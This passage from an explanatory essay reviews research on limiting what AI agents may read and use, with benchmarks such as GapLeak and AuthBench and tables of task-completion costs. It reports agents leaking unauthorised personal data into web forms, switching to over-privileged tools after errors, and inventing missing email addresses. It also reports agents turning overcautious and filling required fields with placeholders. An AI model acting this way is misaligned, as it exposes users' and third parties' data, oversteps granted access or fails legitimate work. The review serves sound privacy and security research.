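How the data leaked would matter as much as the amount. Suppose the agent with broad reading and guarded exits leaked unneeded data only in the bodies of messages it was allowed to send. The purchasing manager's firm could then let its assistant read widely when it worked only for staff, as long as it started each task with an empty context, and restrict its reading when it had to write to an outsider.

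## What narrower reading costs in completed tasks

Restricting what an agent reads may keep it from information its task requires. If the purchasing manager's assistant could open only the payments spreadsheet row for one invoice, it could still tell the supplier when the firm would pay that invoice. But if the supplier had quoted the wrong invoice number, the assistant couldn't open the right row. It could then give up, guess, ask the manager, or look for the answer somewhere it was not supposed to.

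*GapLeak* (November 2026) tested what agents do when they have to fill in a web form that asks for something their users have not supplied. The experiments involved no prompt injection, so no page contained hidden text or told the agent to abandon its task.

### How a missing field leads to a leak

The researchers built four web tasks: applying for a job, returning goods to a shop, booking a trip and completing a medical intake form. In the central experiment, the user gave the agent a summary with everything the task needed except one item, such as an email address or an order number. The agent could find that item in other sources, such as an order history or a full insurance record, but these held far more than the task needed, and the user had not authorised the agent to use them.

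An agent that finds no order number in its summary may look for one in the order history, then the billing page and the address book, and everything it reads stays in its context. The shop's form also has optional boxes, with guidance suggesting that extra details would help, such as a household member who could assist with follow-up. The agent often enters such details from its context, so the shop receives data about the user and about relatives who never dealt with the shop.

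The main tests used six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, in three frameworks, which are programs that let a model operate a browser. Not every model worked in every framework. The researchers ran each available combination ten times per task, for a total of 640 runs for each set of conditions. The tests used invented people and websites. All the models are now several months old.

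### What the agents disclosed

Average unauthorised disclosure was about 37%, but this is not the share of runs that leaked. It combines two scores, both calculated over completed tasks only: 36.2% for the user's own data and 38.6% for other people's. To score the user's own data, the researchers sorted it into categories and gave each a weight from 1 to 5 for sensitivity. A run's score is the average of the share of categories disclosed and the share of the total weight disclosed. The returns task has five categories with a total weight of 16. An agent that disclosed only billing details, which have a weight of 5, would score

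$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{5}+\frac{5}{16}\right)\approx 25.6\%$$

The next table covers all three frameworks. The "suggestive" form is the one whose guidance invites extra details. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Completed without unauthorised disclosure | Share of completed tasks without disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files, honest form | 62.0% | 29.7% | 48% |
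| Complete summary, suggestive form | 59.1% | 31.1% | 53% |
| Incomplete summary, suggestive form | 41.1% or 52.8% | 10.3% | 25% or 20% |
| The same, with mild privacy advice | 38.3% | 20.8% | 54% |
| The same, with strict instructions | 29.8% | 23.3% | 78% |

The mild advice was that the summary should normally be enough. The strict instructions listed the permitted sources and fields, and required the agent to leave blank anything it could not fill in from them. The strict instructions raised success without disclosure from 10.3% to 23.3%, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

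The size of the drop in completed tasks is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for task success before the instructions. The researchers use 52.8% when they discuss the loss, which makes it 23 points. Elsewhere they give 41.1% for the same condition, which makes the loss about 11 points. The 41.1% figure fits better with their statement that the missing item reduced task success by roughly a third.

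Another figure, in the introduction, contradicts the results. The researchers write that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under the strict instructions. They probably subtracted the 23.3% of runs that were completed without unauthorised disclosure from 100%, which counts every failed run as a leak. About 78% of the completed tasks involved no unauthorised disclosure. The strict instructions helped users who would rather submit no form than one that leaks private data, since more than twice as many runs were completed without a leak.

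Some of the lost tasks were also impossible under the rules. The job application form required the applicant's email address, but an agent that obeyed the strict instructions left it blank and failed. GapLeak therefore partly measures the loss from rules that are too strict, which differs from the loss from reading exactly what a task needs.

When the agents had a complete summary and a form that wasn't designed to draw out extra data, they completed 83.3% of tasks and disclosed nothing unauthorised in any of them. Ordinary mistakes caused the failures. This average appears to cover only BrowserUse, one of the three frameworks, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. Another framework, Agent-E, completed at most a fifth of the runs in each task when the summary was incomplete, which lowered the overall averages. Still, the result shows that agents can do these tasks without oversharing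 when they have the information they need and the form doesn't encourage them to add more.

### The cost depended on the task

Results on tasks that involved returning goods improved, without the loss seen in general. In BrowserUse, strict instructions raised the rate of success without disclosure on these tasks from 21.7% to 56.7%. The pages ruled out by the instructions had little to do with the required fields, so the agents lost nothing useful by skipping them.

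With the medical form, strict instructions ended disclosure, but task success fell from 41.7% to around 30%. The agents still opened sensitive records but stopped copying them into the form. With travel bookings, the average disclosure score fell from 34.9% to 8.8%, and task success fell from 50% to 31.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 became so cautious that they wrote placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields and completed no bookings.

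In the job application, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the missing email address in every run instead of searching for it. They leaked nothing but failed the task every time, and an applicant whose agent did this might never hear from the employer. The researchers suggest that agents invent an item when its format is easy to guess and search for it when the format isn't, as with an order number.

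A complete summary did not always help either. In the travel task, several models disclosed more when the summary left nothing out. The researchers attribute this to the agents no longer having to work around a missing item, which gave the form's suggestions more influence on them.

Agents can also reach for wider access after a setback in tasks other than web forms. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, which gives an agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 of 544 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in another 13 and after trying two in another 35. A limit that makes ordinary tools fail more often may therefore lead an agent to use whatever wider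 access it still has.

Telling the agent which tools are powerful helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a privilege label and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. Combined with an instruction to use as little privilege as possible, the labels raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool on seven of eight models, at best from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels alone mostly delayed the agent's switch to a powerful tool until it had tried all the ordinary ones.

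### Instructions are not access limits

GapLeak's strict instructions told agents to avoid certain sources but did not block access to them. The instructions were text in the agent's context, like the privacy instruction in PrivacyPeek, under which over half of the excess reading remained. GapLeak's results therefore show how asking an agent to hold back affects task completion, but not how blocking access would affect it.

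If the agents had been blocked from reading those sources, they could not have disclosed the contents, but they would still have lacked the missing item. An agent that cannot look up an order number can leave the field blank, invent a number or ask the user. The GapLeak experiments do not show how often agents would do each.

The researchers' own remedy checks the form before the agent submits it, without restricting what the agent reads. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each field with the user's summary and clears any optional field whose contents it can't find there. In tests with three models in BrowserUse, this reduced the average disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's own data and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's data. Task success necessarily stayed at 65.0%, because the check never changes a required field.

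That exemption is also a weakness. GPT 5.4 sometimes put private details inside required fields, such as an employer's name in a description of professional experience, and the check did not block them. A dishonest website could exploit this more directly, because its operator decides which fields are required. In the tests, the researchers fixed the list of required fields in advance.

The check also leaves everything the agent has already read in its context. After it removes the billing details from a returns form, the agent still has those details in context when it opens the next page, which may contain a planted instruction. An agent that uses such a check against oversharing still needs separate protection against prompt injection.

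### What enforced limits cost

The best measurements of the effects of enforced limits come from coding agents. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under rules like those many companies use. The strictest setting allowed connections only to 205 listed web domains, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents learned of the rules only through error messages.

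Every agent completed fewer tasks under the strictest setting, with completion rates falling by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. They kept trying until they ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent.

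Success fell mainly on tasks where the rules blocked the usual solution. For 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the restrictions, and success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the researchers had to write new solutions that complied with the rules, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before restricting an agent, a firm can check whether a known way of doing the job still works under the proposed limit. If it does, the limit will probably reduce success only slightly.

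However, the rules in these tests limited connections, changes and administrator rights, while the agents could still read any file their account permitted. Limits on reading might have a smaller effect on task completion, since many tasks need only a few files, or a larger one, since an agent may not detect that a file it needs is hidden.

Strict enforcement can reduce task completion far more than this. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a system that checks every tool call against formally verified rules. Across six areas of work combined, the system reduced the success rate of attacks in the user's own request from 59.9% to 2.5%, and of attacks planted in outside content from 15.4% to 4.5%. But success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, and in travel, finance and legal work it fell to zero. The combined figures leave out medical tasks, where the system blocked agents from registering patients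 and almost nothing succeeded.

### Can anyone know the scope beforehand?

These losses would shrink if someone could list in advance exactly what each task needed. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan et al., 2026) tests whether models can do this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. Before work starts, the model reads the task, looks at the computer's files and lists those the agent may read, change or run. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task, and automated tests showed whether the agent could finish the task with the permissions the model listed and whether an attack would succeed.

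Leading models often left out files that a later step required and, in the same list, included sensitive files that no step used. Making a model more cautious overall would not solve this, because it would remove needed access along with the surplus. More reasoning did not help either, because it made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Some produced lists that were too broad, and others produced lists too narrow to work.

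Splitting the job in two worked better. The model first imagined carrying out the task step by step and listed everything it might use, then removed any entry it could not justify. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced attack success for every model tested.

Training can also help. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent hands parts of a task to helper agents and decides which files and tools each may use. A record of a successful run shows which files an agent opened but not which it needed, so the researchers generated training examples from written procedures that specify what each step requires.

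For the larger of the two models, the share of granted file access that the helpers needed rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and task completion rose from 45.0% to 56.6%. Two other sets of training examples, which did not teach permissions, raised completion slightly, but the needed share fell below 25%. This supports the suggestion that agents take too much access when developers reward only finished tasks. Even in the best version, about 40% of the file permissions granted were unneeded.

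A firm can find out by experiment which permissions a repeated task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that runs a task with all the requested permissions, then removes one permission and runs the task again from the same starting point. If the result still passes the same tests, the agent did not need that permission. The method has to allow for information that is available from more than one source. If the payment date is in both a spreadsheet and an email, the assistant needs access to only one of them, but a firm that tested each removal separately and then removed both would break the task.

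Another approach, used in *PAuth* by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, is to take permissions directly from the request. A request to transfer $100 to Bob permits that transfer and no other. In their AgentDojo tests, the system completed every harmless task without asking for further permissions. However, most AgentDojo tasks are easy to plan from the request alone. Surapani and colleagues warn that other requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request could cover more than the user intended. They recommend judging such systems by how often they wrongly refuse access and how much work they make for users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

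### The costs side by side

The table shows the share of harmless tasks that agents completed with and without each method. The GapLeak forms were manipulative but contained no injected instructions.

| Method | Source | What it limits | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict privacy instructions | *GapLeak* | Reading and disclosure, by instruction only | Web forms with a missing item | 41.1% or 52.8% | 29.8% |
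| Check before submission | *GapLeak* | Optional fields the agent submits | The same forms, three models | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Tool filter | Shavit | Tools available for the task | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| Injection classifier | Shavit | Text that looks like an attack | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| Short hints between two agents | Hu and colleagues | Untrusted text that reaches the acting agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% |
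| Company security rules | Davidovich and colleagues | Connections, changes and administrator rights | 82 coding tasks, 12 agents | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Verified rules for tool calls | *LEANGUARD* | Tool calls | Six areas of work | 60.2% | 24.3% |
| Training on written procedures | *From Procedures to Permissions* | Access granted to helper agents | Team tasks, Qwen3.5-35B | 45.0% | 56.6% |
| Least-privilege training | Tu and Tu | Excess authority, by habit | 500 synthetic tasks, Qwen3.5-4B | About 69% | 99.3% |

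The benchmarks, models and definitions of success all differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The two training methods taught the models how to do the tasks as well as how to use less access, so much of their gain did not come from narrower access. Defences that don't narrow access can also reduce task completion. The injection classifier lowered task completion by 25 points because it mistook harmless text for attacks.

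No row measures the most important case here, an enforced limit that lets an agent read only the private data its task needs. The closest evidence is Noyan's permission classifier, which withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks. This suggests that a limit set by such a classifier could stop an agent from completing up to about a fifth of its tasks, and fewer if the agent can find another way or ask for help.

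### Where narrowing is cheap and where it is expensive

Suppose a task needs $k$ items, and whoever sets the reading limit includes each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The agent then has everything it needs with probability $p^k$. If $p$ is 98%, a task that needs three items has a 94% chance of being possible within the limit, but a task that needs thirty has only a 55% chance. Agents can sometimes work around a missing item, as the coding agents did, but this takes more time and money.

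Answering the supplier is a small, routine task that an agent can complete with narrow reading. The firm pays invoices every week, the request identifies the record, and the payment date has its own field. Narrower reading also rarely prevents an agent from completing tasks like returning goods, where it can leave the boxes for sensitive details empty. Narrowing is harder when a required field calls for a free-text answer, because the same sentence may contain both needed and private information.

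Suppose the manager asks why payments to suppliers have been late since the spring. The cause might be a missing approval, a rejected bank transfer, a disputed delivery or a colleague's absence. Nobody could list the relevant files without already knowing part of the answer, and the assistant may have to open a file to find out that it is irrelevant. Debugging software is similar, since the fault may be far from where the error appears. People can identify the strict minimum scope for such tasks only after completing them.

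The tool filter did not reduce the number of tasks agents completed on AgentDojo, but agents using it failed most of the harmless tasks on AgentDyn, where they discover what they need as they go. Twin Agent's hint budget has a similar tradeoff between completed tasks and security.

### Asking for more access midway

An agent that can ask for more access does not need a perfect limit at the start, because a limit that is too narrow leads to a question instead of a failed task. In the example with thirty items, an average of only 0.6 items would be missing per task. A limit that would otherwise block 45% of such tasks could therefore be workable, since most of the blocked tasks would need only one question.

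*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes Portico, a system for controlling such requests. Developers declare in advance what extra access a task might need. Suppose a coding agent is changing a time limit in one file and finds that the change affects a second file. If the developers have declared the second file, the agent can request it and use it for that step, after which it loses access. The agent cannot add files to the declared list, so a request for an unrelated note fails. This limits what an attacker can obtain through a planted instruction, though anything the agent has read stays in its context after the access ends. Developers must also foresee which extra files might matter, which is difficult in an open-ended search.

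*GapLeak* argues that people can protect their data better by approving access to a source before the agent reads it than by approving a finished form. By the time a user sees the form, the agent has read the sensitive records and filled in the boxes, and the result looks complete.

The agent can also ask the user for the missing item instead of asking for access to where it is stored. If the user types in an order number, the agent doesn't need to open the order history and read everything the user has bought. The purchasing manager could supply the correct invoice number in a few seconds, which would keep the other suppliers' records out of the agent's context.

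GapLeak gives a rough idea of how much such an answer could help, because a complete summary gives the agent what it would have had if the user had supplied the missing item. With the suggestive form, completing the summary raised task success from 41.1% (the lower of the two baselines) to 59.1%, and success without disclosure from 10.3% to 31.1%. The researchers did not test agents that stopped to ask, so these figures don't account for the delay or any mistakes in the user's answer.

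Nearly half of the tasks completed with a full summary still involved unauthorised disclosure, because the agents could open the other sources and the form had room for extra details. Answering the agent's question supplies the missing information but leaves the agent with access it doesn't need, so the user would also need a limit on those sources or a check on the form.

Asking the user too often would weaken the protection, since users of Claude Code already approve nearly all permission requests. A dishonest website could also trigger questions by marking unnecessary fields as required. But a user can refuse when a shop requires a tax number to take back a pair of shoes, whereas an agent told to complete the return may just find the number.
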